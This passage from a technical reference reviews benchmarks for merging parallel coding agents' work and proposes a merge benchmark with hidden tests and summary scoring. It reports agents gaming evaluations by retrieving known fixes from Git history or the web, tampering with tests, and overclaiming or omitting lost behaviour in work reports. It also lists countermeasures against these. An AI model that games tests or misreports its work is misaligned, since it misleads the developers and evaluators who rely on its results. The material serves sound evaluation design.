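| Two agents with messages and both requirements | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

The single agent can combine two requirements better than its 62% score indicates. Most of its failures came from details such as putting code in the wrong function or returning a value in the wrong form, and it reached 98% once it could run the tests.

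Access to tests helped parallel agents much less. When each agent could run its own side's tests, each side's version passed in 98% of the contradictory tasks, but the merged version passed in only 38%. Almost all the remaining failures therefore came from combining the two versions.

Contradictory and complementary tasks usually fail in different ways. In 58% of the failures that parallel Opus agents had on contradictory tasks, both versions passed their own tests but no combination of them worked. Git reported a conflict in 98% of these cases. Under the classification that Schesch and colleagues use for merge tools, these conflicts would count as unhandled merges rather than incorrect ones, because a developer would know that something needed fixing. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the changes merged cleanly but the result broke because the two sides used different names,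 parameters or data formats.

### What communication recovers

Telling the agents about each other did not significantly improve Opus's results. Among the message settings, Opus did best when the agents exchanged messages at set times and each had its own inbox, reaching 32% on contradictory tasks and 77% on complementary ones. On contradictory tasks, this setting used 2.2 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as a single agent with both requirements, by the researchers' weighted count.

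The agents usually discussed the right code, but too late. In the settings with messages, 88% of the conversations on contradictory tasks were about the code both sides had to change, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But about a third of the messages went unread, and agents read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. Late reading can't fully explain why the messages didn't help, since CooperBench delivered messages automatically and the success rate still didn't rise.

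Giving each agent the other's requirement helped far more. Opus's score on contradictory tasks rose to 56%, close to the single agent's 62%. In 85% of these conversations, the agents assigned the disputed code to one of them, and the share of runs with conflicts fell from 67% to 18%. In 15% of the conversations, one agent took on both requirements and the other withdrew.

Agents can also divide the code before they start. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes a system in which agents claim files and tell each other their plans. It reports no semantic conflicts in its main set of runs. The reported rate for CodeCRDT, a system in which agents edit the same text at the same time, is 5% to 10%. Claiming files would not prevent every failure, because a change in one file can break code in another.

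### Combining the patches afterwards

Mediratta and colleagues combine the two agents' patches in three ways. They apply one after the other, merge them with Git, or have the small model from CooperBench resolve the conflicts. A task counts as solved if any of the three results passes the tests. These are the rates for each method on contradictory tasks:

| Agents | One after the other | Git merge | Small model |
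| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8, unaware of each other | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| Opus 4.8, best message setting | 22% | 22% | 32% |
| Open models, unaware of each other | 7% | 9% | 19% |
| Open models, best message setting | 10% | 14% | 28% |

The small model roughly doubled the open models' scores compared with a Git merge. Opus's gains were too small to be statistically significant with 50 tasks. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that merging afterwards repairs little of the damage.

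But that conclusion applies only to this model. It has half a billion parameters, and its developers kept it small so that it would fix only trivial conflicts. Its input is the conflicting lines and about five lines on either side, without the rest of the program or the requirements. In the Ansible example, it would have to guess why one side rewrote the function and the other added an option. A capable agent that could read both requirements and run the program might do much better, but ParallACT doesn't test one in that role.

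### Failures after a clean merge

STALE, a benchmark from Xia and colleagues, tests for failures that Git does not report. They count a test failure as interference only if the test passes with each agent's patch alone and fails with the two patches combined.

They first looked for examples in the history of Django, a Python framework for building websites. From 685 accepted pull requests, they formed 4,262 pairs that edited a file in common. They kept the 417 pairs that merged cleanly and whose tests worked from a shared base. Agents then carried out the two tasks in each pair separately, without seeing each other's work.

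The first results seemed to show far more interference than there was, for two reasons. Some agents had edited test files, which could keep the official tests from running the same way each time. The researchers had also run only left's tests on left's patch and only right's tests on right's patch, but both sets on the merged version. If right's patch alone broke one of left's tests, the failure would first show up in the merged version and look like a result of the merge.

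Xia and colleagues corrected this by discarding the agents' edits to tests and running both sets of tests on every version. Only 1 of 834 runs then showed interference.

The corrected rule, as the paper states it, can also miss real interference. A test for a feature that only left adds will normally fail on right's patch, because the feature doesn't exist there. Under the rule, this test can never count, even if the merge breaks the feature. The price cache, the paper's opening example, is such a case, because the version with the cache has no bulk update to test.

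Running the tests on the base as well, as SMAT does, would separate the false alarms from the real losses:

| What left's test checks | Base | Left | Right | Merged | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An old behaviour that right's patch breaks by itself | pass | pass | fail | fail | right's patch |
| A new feature of left's that the merge breaks | fail | pass | fail | fail | the merge |

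The corrected rule discards both rows. The result of 1 in 834 therefore shows that merging almost never broke something that worked with each patch alone. It is little evidence of how often merging broke a feature that only one patch had added.

Xia and colleagues suggest that the number is also low because development and review had already made the accepted pull requests compatible. They kept only pairs whose original patches merged cleanly, which has a similar effect.

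They then built tasks that would fail. A script changes one of 12 real Django functions by renaming it, adding a required argument or changing the type of its result. An agent that hasn't seen this change writes new code that uses the function. GPT-5.5's code failed after the merge in 105 of 108 runs (97%). The researchers must have counted interference differently here, because the tests check new code that doesn't exist in the scripted version.

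The 97% figure is almost useless as a measure of the model's skill, since no agent can guess a function's new name, but it does show that the failures come from missing information. When the agent received a short message describing the other change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. Some of the remaining runs failed because the patches no longer merged cleanly. Among the runs whose patches did merge cleanly, 93% succeeded.

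A script wrote the message after the other change was complete, so it was accurate and arrived in time. Agents that work at the same time may be able to share only a plan or an unfinished patch, and Xia and colleagues haven't tested whether sharing these helps as much.

### Noticing conflicts among finished changes

*BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a queue of finished pull requests, and the agent must decide which ones to merge and in what order, without changing the code. Its 581 pull requests were newly written for 18 real projects, and each applies cleanly to its project's starting version. Some conflict with each other, some depend on another, and some work only as a complete group. The agent can run the public tests, but hidden tests also check for problems that the public ones miss.

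The main score is calculated separately for each group of related pull requests. If at most three requests in a group can be merged safely and the agent merges two of them, it gets two thirds of a point. If it merges an unsafe combination, it gets nothing for that group. Of the six models tested, the best three scored 67%, 62% and 58%. The best simple procedure, which goes through the queue one request at a time and relies on the public tests, scored 53%.

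Only 8 of 324 runs handled an entire queue correctly. The agents also had to list the relations they found between requests. The models found 35% to 58% of these relations, on a measure that gives more weight to those whose omission would allow an unsafe merge. The researchers chose the mix of relations to be difficult, so these rates don't show how agents would do on an ordinary project's queue.

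Subramanian and colleagues ask which pairs of pull requests to check first for textual conflicts. They had found that agents' changes often conflict even when the agents edited no file in common, because the branches started from different versions of the project. A better warning sign than a shared edited file is any file that has changed on both branches since their last common version, whoever changed it. On 497 pairs from projects held out for testing, this rule caught 95% of the 117 conflicts.

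Subramanian and colleagues also trained a statistical model to rank the pairs by risk. Checking the riskiest third found 81% of the conflicts, and checking the riskiest half found 97%. But Git takes only about 0.02 seconds to check a typical pair, so they recommend checking every pair whenever possible. A ranking would be more useful for slow checks, such as building each merged version and running its tests. They haven't tried this, and a model trained on textual conflicts may predict semantic ones poorly.

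The same data let them simulate delaying an agent's work when it seemed likely to edit the same files as work in progress. The delays removed a median of 92% of the overlaps but made the whole series of tasks take 65% longer. Doing one task at a time removed all the overlaps but took 167% longer. Fewer overlaps should mean fewer textual conflicts, but the simulation didn't measure conflicts or run any merged code.

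### When a user edits the code

An agent can also encounter someone else's change in the middle of its own task. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who edits the code while the agent is fixing a bug. The edits average seven lines, and each appears with a message from the user when the agent reaches that part of the program. The researchers designed each edit to leave the bug unfixed and to make the tests fail when added to a correct fix.

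Across nine models tested on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the share of solved tasks fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, but the best models lost little. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. In 63% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still in the program at the end. In others, the agent replaced that code but didn't check the result properly.

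The message makes the user's edit easy to notice, so the benchmark mainly tests how the agent responds to it. The right response is always to remove or rewrite the edit, because the tests check only the original task. In a real merge, an agent that overrides the other side's change this readily could lose something the user wanted.

### Integrating two finished branches

The benchmarks differ in what they give the agent and in what does the merging:

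| Benchmark | What the agent works with | Ability tested | What does the merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooperBench | one requirement and messages | avoiding | Git, a fixed rule or a small model |
| ParallACT | one requirement, with messages in some settings | avoiding | Git, a fixed rule or a small model |
| STALE | one requirement, with a message in some settings | avoiding | Git |
| BulkPR-Bench | many finished pull requests | noticing | a program that applies the agent's choices |
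| SWE-Touch | one requirement and a user's edit | responding to a change | the agent, but only its own task counts |

None of these benchmarks gives one agent two finished branches and the requirements behind both. GitGoodBench comes closer, since its agent has access to both branches, but it covers only conflicts that Git reports and accepts only the developer's exact text. Subramanian and colleagues have prepared a set of real conflicts for models to resolve, but they haven't published any model's results on it. Xiong and colleagues compare their benchmark with related work, but their comparison doesn't include a benchmark of this kind either. MCon4J, for example, produces tests for conflicts rather than a merged program.

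The closest evidence comes from another setting in ParallACT, where two agents work in turn. The second agent starts from the first agent's finished code but knows only its own requirement. Opus solved 54% of the contradictory tasks and 77% of the complementary ones this way. These rates are far higher than those of two parallel agents and not much lower than those of a single agent with both requirements. In the Ansible example, the second agent added its option to the rewritten function, and the result passed both sides' tests.

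The second agent has an easier job than one that merges two finished branches, because only one of the changes exists when it starts. But it has less information, since it doesn't know what the first agent was asked to do, and this seems to cause many of the failures. In 23% of the handovers on contradictory tasks, the second agent removed at least half of the lines the first had added. Across all runs in which two agents worked in turn, the first requirement was met in 37% of the runs with such a removal and 73% of the runs without one.

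Mediratta and colleagues found that giving agents access to the edit history, which showed who had made which edit, raised the share of handovers with large removals from 15% to 30%. They had expected it to make agents more careful. The agents often compared the earlier edits with their own requirement, concluded that the edits were a failed attempt at the same task, and replaced them.

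## Building merge tasks for agents

The following design is this reference's own proposal for a benchmark in which one agent merges two finished branches. Most of its parts rest on earlier findings, but nobody has built or tested it as a whole.

### What the agent receives and delivers

Each proposed task gives the agent three things:

- a repository in a container where the program builds and its tests run
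- two finished branches, left and right, that start from the same base
- a statement of what each branch was for

The agent must either deliver one merged version or hand the task back and explain which two behaviours clash and what a person needs to decide.

The agent gets the whole repository because the clashing edits are often in different parts of the program. The container has to be able to run the code because agents fix many of their mistakes once they can test their work. The agent can run the tests already in each branch, but the grader's *required tests* are hidden because an agent that can read them may write code that satisfies only those tests.

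The option to hand a conflict back unresolved comes from Merge-Bench, where models differed widely in how many conflicts they left in place. If every task required a merge, the scores would not reflect that difference in caution.

### Three groups of merges

| Group | What Git does | Correct outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported conflicts | stops and marks the hunks | a merge that keeps both behaviours |
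| Silent interference | merges without a message | a merge with the interference repaired |
| Harmless merges | merges without a message | Git's merge, or one that behaves the same |

Developers resolve most reported conflicts by keeping one side, so a case should enter the first group only if neither branch alone passes all the required tests. Some of the remaining cases will still be easy, since keeping both sides' text solved many conflicts in CooperBench. Benchmark builders should try that rule on every case and label the ones it solves.

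Build conflicts don't count as silent interference.

Harmless merges test whether an agent is needlessly cautious. Without them, an agent could look careful by handing back every clean merge or rewriting code that was fine. Xia and colleagues include 23 pairs of unrelated changes as controls, but such pairs are easy to recognise as safe. Harmless merges that look dangerous are harder controls. Santos de Jesus and colleagues examined one from Dropwizard, a Java framework. Right replaced direct uses of a field with calls to a method that returns it, and left added a call that uses the same field. Their analysis flagged the merge, although right's edit doesn't change behaviour.

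The instructions should be identical for all three groups, so that an agent facing a clean merge can't tell in advance whether anything is wrong with it.

### The admission rule

The proposed rule admits a case to either of the first two groups if it passes four checks:

1. Left passes left's required tests, and right passes right's.
2. Tests of new behaviour fail on the base.
3. Git's automatic merge fails at least one required test. An unresolved conflict counts as a failure.
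4. A reference merge, written by someone who knows both requirements, passes all the required tests.

For a harmless merge, the automatic merge must pass all the required tests, so it serves as its own reference.

These checks adapt the ones used for ParallACT. The second check also draws on a problem Xia and colleagues had when pairing old pull requests. In one pair, the later request's base already contained a helper function that the earlier request had added, so the interaction they wanted to test had disappeared.

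The price cache would pass if someone who has read both branches added the test that exposes the bug. In the reference merge, the bulk update would clear the cache.

A required test can reject good merges if it checks the exact output of one branch, like the generated test for 23 list entries. An independently written second reference merge would expose some of these tests. Coding tasks usually have more than one good solution. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), 21 models each attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified five times. Of the 500 tasks, 474 had at least one successful run, and these averaged about 82 successful runs each. Most of the successful patches remained distinct after the researchers combined near-duplicates.

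The admission rule should be stricter than the five-run rule of Schesch and colleagues and require five passes out of five on each branch and on the reference merge. A test that fails half the time would then get through only about 3% of the time. The stricter rule will also exclude some real bugs involving several threads, along with the unreliable tests.

Passing tests are weaker evidence for the harmless cases, since the tests may miss the interference. A mislabelled case would penalise an agent for noticing it. Each harmless case therefore also needs a written argument for why the changes don't interfere. The 66 that Santos de Jesus and colleagues labelled already have one each.

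### Requirements that cannot both hold

Some pairs of requirements can't both be satisfied by any merged version, such as prices of 110 and 95 for the same item. These pairs form a separate set, where the correct response is for the agent to hand the task back.

This set has a different admission rule. Each branch must still pass its own tests, but two required tests must check for different results from the same call in the same state. This contradiction proves that no honest merge exists, which a failed search for one could not prove.

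*ImpossibleBench*, a precedent for impossible tasks, alters existing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written specification, and measures how often agents exploit the tests. In the merge set, a merged version could likewise pass both contradictory tests only by detecting them or tampering with them.

Each impossible case should be paired with a solvable one that has similar wording. For example, the shop's tax and the percentage discount give the same price in either order, so the agent should merge them. An agent that hands back every combination of a tax and a discount would fail the solvable half of these cases.

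### Where the cases can come from

| Source | Realism | Yield | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled research datasets | real merges by people | about 30 cases with interference, 66 without | both sides edited the same method |
| Merges followed by a repair or revert | real failures | probably low for semantic conflicts | only failures that someone noticed |
| Unreviewed parallel agent work | closest to the intended use | many textual conflicts, unknown for semantic ones | a few projects and agents dominate |
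| Constructed changes | depends on who or what writes them | high | only the mechanisms that the builder thought of |

**Labelled datasets** remove the most difficult step, deciding whether two changes interfere. *The Effect of Pointer Analysis on Semantic Conflict Detection* (2025) still relied on the same 99 labelled cases, explaining that labelling often requires a deep understanding of the merged code. The cases also need work before an agent can use them. Santos de Jesus and colleagues had to edit the build settings by hand for 31 of their 54 merges, and they built only the merged versions, whereas a merge task also needs the base, left and right versions to run. The labels record only whether changes interfere, so someone must still judge which cases either programmer would mind.

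**Repairs and reverts** point to failures that mattered enough for someone to fix or undo them. *Can Pre-trained Language Models be Used to Resolve Textual and Semantic Merge Conflicts?* (2021) found repairs in Microsoft's Edge browser by looking for a later commit that changed the line with the compiler error and removed the error. This report calls these build conflicts, although the paper's title calls them semantic. A wrong result at run time leaves no error message to match, so its repair is harder to find.

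Other searches of project history suggest a low yield. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* covered 35 projects and found four conflicts in behaviour. Running tests revealed only one, and the researchers found the other three by reading merges that Git could not complete. In three more merges a test failed, but they couldn't work out how the failure was related to the merge. Three of the four conflicts came from tests that expected old behaviour. The fourth, from the search engine Elasticsearch, is a better model for a task. Left made all existing query parsers inherit from a new class, while right added a parser built the old way. The developers made the new parser inherit from the new class too.

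**Unreviewed agent work** avoids the main weakness of accepted pull requests like those in STALE, which is that review may already have made them compatible. Xia and colleagues call for recording parallel agents' work before anyone reviews or repairs it, including the shared starting version, each agent's patch and the states in between.

Public pull requests are a partial substitute. Ogenrwot and Businge found thousands with textual conflicts, but these have no reference merge, and many of the branches are out of date. The sample should include conflicts over whole files. Xu and colleagues found that 27% of the conflicts Git reported between agents' pull requests arose because one agent had deleted a file that the other had changed. In another 15%, both agents had created the same file with different contents.

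**Constructed changes** can supply as many cases as needed, but they are easy to make badly. *Automated Regression Unit Test Generation for Program Merges* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2020) started from 438 real bugs in Java programs. The buggy program was the base version and the fixed program was the left version. To make the right version, a tool made one small change to the buggy program, on a line that the test for the fix executes. The researchers kept the case if that test failed after the merge. In 292 of the 389 resulting conflicting merges, the two sides had changed different classes, a kind of conflict that the labelled datasets mostly lack.

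But nobody wanted the change on the right side of the merge, so no one can honestly state its purpose, and the best merge would discard it. Ji and colleagues warn that results on these cases may not carry over to real merges. The proposed rule would exclude these cases unless the right side had its own requirement and tests.

Mediratta and colleagues show a better way to construct cases. Before they reviewed ParallACT's model-written requirements by hand, a separate audit rejected pairs that read like two halves of one assignment, as well as any statement that mentioned the other side's requirement, files or tests.

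Their failed runs could be the easiest starting point. In many of them, two agents produced branches that each passed their own tests but could not be combined. The contradictory tasks already have requirements, combined tests and a working joint solution. Nearly all of these runs would supply reported conflicts. The complementary tasks could supply silent interference, but they have only a joint test, so someone would have to write tests for each side.

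A reasonable first set of tasks would take reported conflicts from agents' parallel runs, silent interference from constructed requirements and the labelled datasets, and harmless merges from the 66 labelled cases. The builder should balance each group by change size, refactoring, changed interfaces and distant dependencies, because these make merges hard in different ways.

### How much intent to disclose

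An agent can fail because it didn't understand what a branch was for, or because it understood and still wrote the wrong code. To separate these failures, the proposal runs each case at three levels, with a fresh agent each time:

| Level | Information about intent |
| --- | --- |
| Code only | each branch is one commit with a neutral message |
| Commit messages | the same commits, with the original messages |
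| Full requirements | the same commits, with the written task behind each branch |

The code and the required tests stay the same at each level of information. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 cases with code only, and those 50 plus another 20 with full requirements. In the 20 additional cases, the agent probably failed to infer the intent from the code alone. In the remaining 30, it probably failed to implement the intent, or the requirements are still unclear. Agents' results vary between runs, so each level needs several runs per case.

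"Code only" still reveals some intent, since the branches contain names, comments and tests. Removing these would make the task less realistic.

More information can also make results worse. In ParallACT, agents that saw who had made which edit overwrote each other's work more often. History also made it easier to undo changes. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents restoring earlier edits used Git's own commands in 31% of cases with history and 7% without. The results should therefore be compared case by case, because an average could hide cases that got worse.

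The correct answer can depend on the level of information the agent gets. An agent that sees only the code can't know whether the shop's tax applies before or after a fixed discount, so it should hand the task back. If it gets a full requirement that states the order, it should merge. For each case and level, two people who see only what the agent sees should decide whether the information is enough to determine the answer.

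### Answers left in the repository

A merge from a public project usually comes with its solution. The developers' merge is the next commit after the two branches, and any repair follows later. Agents do look for such answers:

- An agent working on bluemonday, a Go package that cleans web pages, decided to search the history for the original fix before it had edited any code, according to *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026).
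- *The Verification Horizon* (2026) records an agent that searched the history of a Microsoft project for the number of a pull request connected to the fix.
- Superconductor, a company that benchmarks coding agents, found agents using GitHub's command-line tool to look for the original pull request.

For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works on the coding tool Cursor, had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. The agent found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and searched the Git history for it in 9%. When Jain sealed the history and restricted the network, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so a leak that barely affects one model can distort the score of its successor.

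*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measures how access to later Git commits affects scores. Its containers for 300 tasks still held these commits, including the fixes. For programs not written in Python, the setup had removed the link to the online repository but left the local history intact. Deleting the later commits lowered Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 percentage points, and none of the eight models tested improved. Each model had only one run per setting, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

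*FrogNano* (2026) treats reading commits from before the base as ordinary debugging, and later commits as a leak if they concern the same issue and influenced the agent's answer. A merge task needs a different boundary, because both branches are later than the base. The agent may read any commit in the history of left or right, but not the developers' merge or anything after it. A standard clean-up that deletes everything after the base would delete the branches too.

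| Countermeasure | What it prevents | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new repository with only base, left and right | finding the merge or a later repair in the history | the agent loses older history that could explain the code |
| Keeping the history behind both branches and deleting the rest | the same, if the clean-up is complete | more work, and a missed tag or log entry can expose the answer |
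| Banning commands that show history | some searches | the agent loses ordinary tools for merging |
| Blocking the network except for package downloads | finding the answer on the web | the agent loses online documentation and linked discussions |
| Auditing the agent's actions afterwards | counting retrieved answers as successes | time, and some wrong accusations |

The first option suits the main benchmark because it is simple and works with all three disclosure levels. It adapts the approach of *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, which gives the agent a new repository with a single commit. A merge needs three commits instead, so that Git can find the base. The second option resembles Superconductor's clean-up, which keeps the history up to the base and deletes every other reference, log entry and unreachable object. It would suit a smaller experiment on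 whether older history helps.

Banning commands is a poor fit for merge tasks. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids two of Git's history commands and, where it can't disable them, counts a successful run as failed if it used them. But a programmer doing a merge would normally use both commands to see what each branch changed.

Even when the web is blocked, an agent can find evidence of the developers' solution. In one of Jain's cases, the container included a copy of the program built after the fix. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug with that copy and inferred that a fix existed. An allowed package service may also offer a later release of the project that the agent is merging. That release may contain the developers' solution, so the filter should block the project by name.

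### Answers learned in training

Container settings cannot remove what a model remembers from training, such as the public resolutions that Schesch and Ernst collected. In cases of silent interference, remembering the developers' merge could mislead an agent because that merge contains the bug, but remembering the later repair would help the agent.

Private code avoids most of this problem, but other researchers can't check the results. Merges that postdate a model's training work only until the next model arrives. Writing new requirements for existing public code is a better compromise, since nobody has made the merges they require, but it takes effort and the requirements must stay unpublished.

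For public cases, the builder can also check for memorization with little extra work by changing one requirement, along with its branch and tests, so that the published resolution fails. An agent that solves the original case but submits the published resolution for the altered one is probably relying on memory.

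## Scoring an agent's merge

Like the tasks, the following grading scheme is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The grader records each attempt as a correct merge, a wrong merge, or a task the agent handed back. For a wrong merge, the grader also records which behaviour the merge lost and whether the agent's summary mentioned the loss.

### Four sets of hidden tests

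The required tests fall into four sets, shown here for the price cache:

| Set | What it checks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | behaviour that neither side altered | read a price, change it with the old update function, and read the new price |
| Left | left's intended change | two reads cause only one database query |
| Right | right's intended change | the bulk update changes a price |
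| Joint | how the two changes must work together | read a price, change it with the bulk update, and read the new price |

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of this for tasks that add features to an existing program. A result is fully satisfactory only if the new features work and everything the program did before still works. A merge has two sets of new behaviour, plus any interactions between them.

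A merge is right if it builds and passes all four sets. One failing test fails the whole set, and further failures in that set change nothing, because several tests can detect the same defect, as Xia and colleagues point out. The pattern of failed sets then indicates the fault:

| What the agent did | Unchanged | Left | Right | Joint | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted Git's merge | pass | pass | pass | fail | joint rule missed |
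| Removed the cache | pass | fail | pass | pass | left's change dropped |
| Left out the bulk update | pass | pass | fail | fail | right's change dropped |
| Made the bulk update clear the cache, but deleted that step from the old update function | fail | pass | pass | pass | old behaviour broken |
| Made the bulk update clear the cache | pass | pass | pass | pass | none |

A joint test can't replace the other sets. A program without a cache never returns a stale price, so the merge that removed the cache passes the joint test. A missing change can also make the joint test fail, so a failure points to a missed joint rule only if the left and right sets both pass.

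### The same tests on every version

Before any agent attempts a task, the builder runs every test on base, left, right and the reference merge. Left's and right's tests must give the results that the admission rule requires, and a test that can't run on base counts as failed. Unchanged tests must pass on all four versions. Joint tests must pass on the reference merge but may give any result on the other three. For example, the joint test for the price cache passes on right, which has no cache.

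When an agent delivers its merge, the grader copies the program into a fresh container, replaces the test files with its own copies and runs the same tests. The agent therefore can't change its score by editing the grading tests, whether it updates an outdated test or deletes an inconvenient one. The grader should run individual tests rather than whole test files, which Xia and colleagues found can bring in unrelated or flaky tests.

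AgentSWE shows how important it is to keep the tests hidden. Its agents built complete programs from a written requirement and two visible example cases. Eleven of these programs scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

### When a test for one side has to go

In the tax-and-discount example, left's test expects a price of 110 and right's expects 95. If the requirements state that the discount comes off before tax, the correct price is 104.5, so a correct merge fails both tests, and a joint test that expects 104.5 has to replace them. The price that a wrong merge returns still identifies the fault. A price of 95 means the tax is missing, 110 means the discount is missing, and 105 means the program applies them in the wrong order.

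One-sided tests can stay if the other side's change doesn't affect their results. If the shop has some tax-free items, right's test can use one of those and still expect 95.

When a one-sided test fails on the reference merge, someone who knows both requirements should decide whether to keep it. They should remove it only if the other side's requirement calls for a different result, and then write a joint test to replace it. Otherwise, a bug in the reference merge could lead the builder to discard the test that exposed it.

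### Two agents on 100 tasks

Suppose agents X and Y attempt the same 100 tasks, with these made-up results:

| Group | Tasks | X: right / handed back / wrong | Y: right / handed back / wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported conflicts | 40 | 30 / 7 / 3 | 25 / 13 / 2 |
| Silent interference | 30 | 12 / 2 / 16 | 14 / 13 / 3 |
| Harmless merges | 30 | 28 / 1 / 1 | 21 / 8 / 1 |
| All | 100 | 70 / 10 / 20 | 60 / 34 / 6 |

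The effort score of Schesch and colleagues applies directly, and a task the agent hands back counts as an unhandled merge. At k = 3, X scores 1 − (10 + 3 × 20)/100 = 0.30 and Y scores 1 − (34 + 3 × 6)/100 = 0.48. The last row below is for plain Git, which gets the harmless merges right, leaves the reported conflicts to a person, and gets every case of silent interference wrong.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
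| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Plain Git | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.90 |

The two agents save the same amount of work when 10 + 20k = 34 + 6k, which gives k ≈ 1.71. X saves more when k is lower, and Y saves more when k is higher. Nobody has measured k, so evaluations should report results for a range of k values.

The groups show what each agent needs to improve. Of X's 20 wrong merges, 16 involve silent interference, so X accepts clean merges too readily. Y hands back 8 of the 30 harmless merges, which Git would have completed correctly by itself.

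The overall score also depends on the mix of tasks, and a benchmark contains far more interference than ordinary work. Suppose that 16% of a project's merges have reported conflicts, 2% have silent interference (a guess, since the true rate is unknown) and 82% are harmless. With the same success rates in each group, at k = 3 X would score 0.79, Y 0.61 and plain Git 0.78. Y is the better agent on the benchmark at this k, but in this project using it would create more work than using plain Git.

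### How certain the scores are

If an agent gets a share p of n tasks right, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 70 out of 100, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.046. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 9 percentage points, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be between 61% and 79%.

This formula gives intervals that are slightly too narrow for small benchmarks. In simulations with 100 questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 60% to 78% here. The difference matters more for rare errors. If an agent made no wrong merges in 20 tasks, the simple formula would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval would extend up to 16%. Groups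 are also small samples, so X's 12 right answers out of 30 on silent interference are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 25% to 58%.

Effort scores are less certain than success rates because each wrong merge counts k times. At k = 3, the margins of error are about 0.23 for X and 0.15 for Y. If the agents had attempted different tasks, Y's lead of 0.18 would have a margin of error of 0.28 and could easily be due to chance.

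Comparing the agents task by task reduces the margin of error, because tasks on which both do equally well or badly cancel out. Suppose X and Y have the same outcome on 74 tasks. On the other 26, Y hands back 12 that X gets right and 12 that X gets wrong, and Y gets 2 right that X gets wrong. The margin on Y's lead then shrinks to 0.17, so the lead is just large enough to be convincing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends publishing the smallest gap that a benchmark can detect in a paired comparison, and finds that many gaps between neighbours on two public leaderboards are smaller than that. Outcomes on tasks from the same project tend to be alike, which widens all of these margins.

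An agent's results also vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each agent configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, but only 15.5% in every one of five runs. A merge benchmark should publish both the average and the share solved in every run, since a developer usually lets an agent attempt a merge once.

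More runs reduce this variation, though slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a gain of 2 points on those 500 tasks takes about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36. Repeating the same 100 merges doesn't show how an agent would do on other merges, so a builder should add tasks as well as runs if possible.

### Does the summary mention what was lost?

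A developer can decide whether to restore a cache if they know that the merge dropped it, but they may not check if the agent reports that both changes are in place. The proposal therefore requires a short summary with each merge and scores the summary separately.

The failed tests show which behaviours are missing. For each one, the summary gets one of three labels:

- *admission* if it names the missing behaviour
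- *omission* if it doesn't mention it
- *overclaim* if it states that the behaviour still works

The labels come from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents to review every file in a collection, then checked which files each agent had opened.

An agent's admission that its merge changed behaviour has to be specific. For security scanners, *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) counts a skipped file as disclosed only if the delivered results name it or contain a count of skipped items that someone can trace to it. By the same standard, "prices are no longer cached" would disclose a change in a merge, but "some behaviour may have changed" would be too vague.

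The main figure is the share of lost behaviours that the agent names in its summaries. By itself, this would reward an agent that lists every conceivable loss, so the grader also needs the share of these warnings that are correct. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, suggest checking such a scoring system with three reports on the same piece of work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. Only the score for the report should change, while the score for the work should stay the same. For the same reason, a wrong merge still counts as wrong in the effort score even if the agent admits the loss in its summary, because otherwise an agent could avoid the penalty by attaching a disclaimer to every merge.

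Nobody seems to have measured how accurate agents' merge summaries are. Four studies from 2026 checked other kinds of report:

| Study | What it checked | Share with a problem | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gong and colleagues | 23,247 pull request descriptions | 1.7% | description clearly doesn't fit the code |
| Wang and colleagues | 61 final reports | 15% | false claim of completion |
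| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports | 37% | at least one false or unsupported claim |
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 incomplete file reviews | 80% | overclaim or omission |

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rate, but it used the crudest check, an automatic score based on the description's length, the types of file it mentions and the kind of task. On pull requests labelled by people, the score detected only 55% of the mismatches. It also couldn't show whether a behaviour had survived. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) likewise finds that agents' descriptions are generally close in meaning to their edits, but a description can be about the right code and still make a false claim about it.

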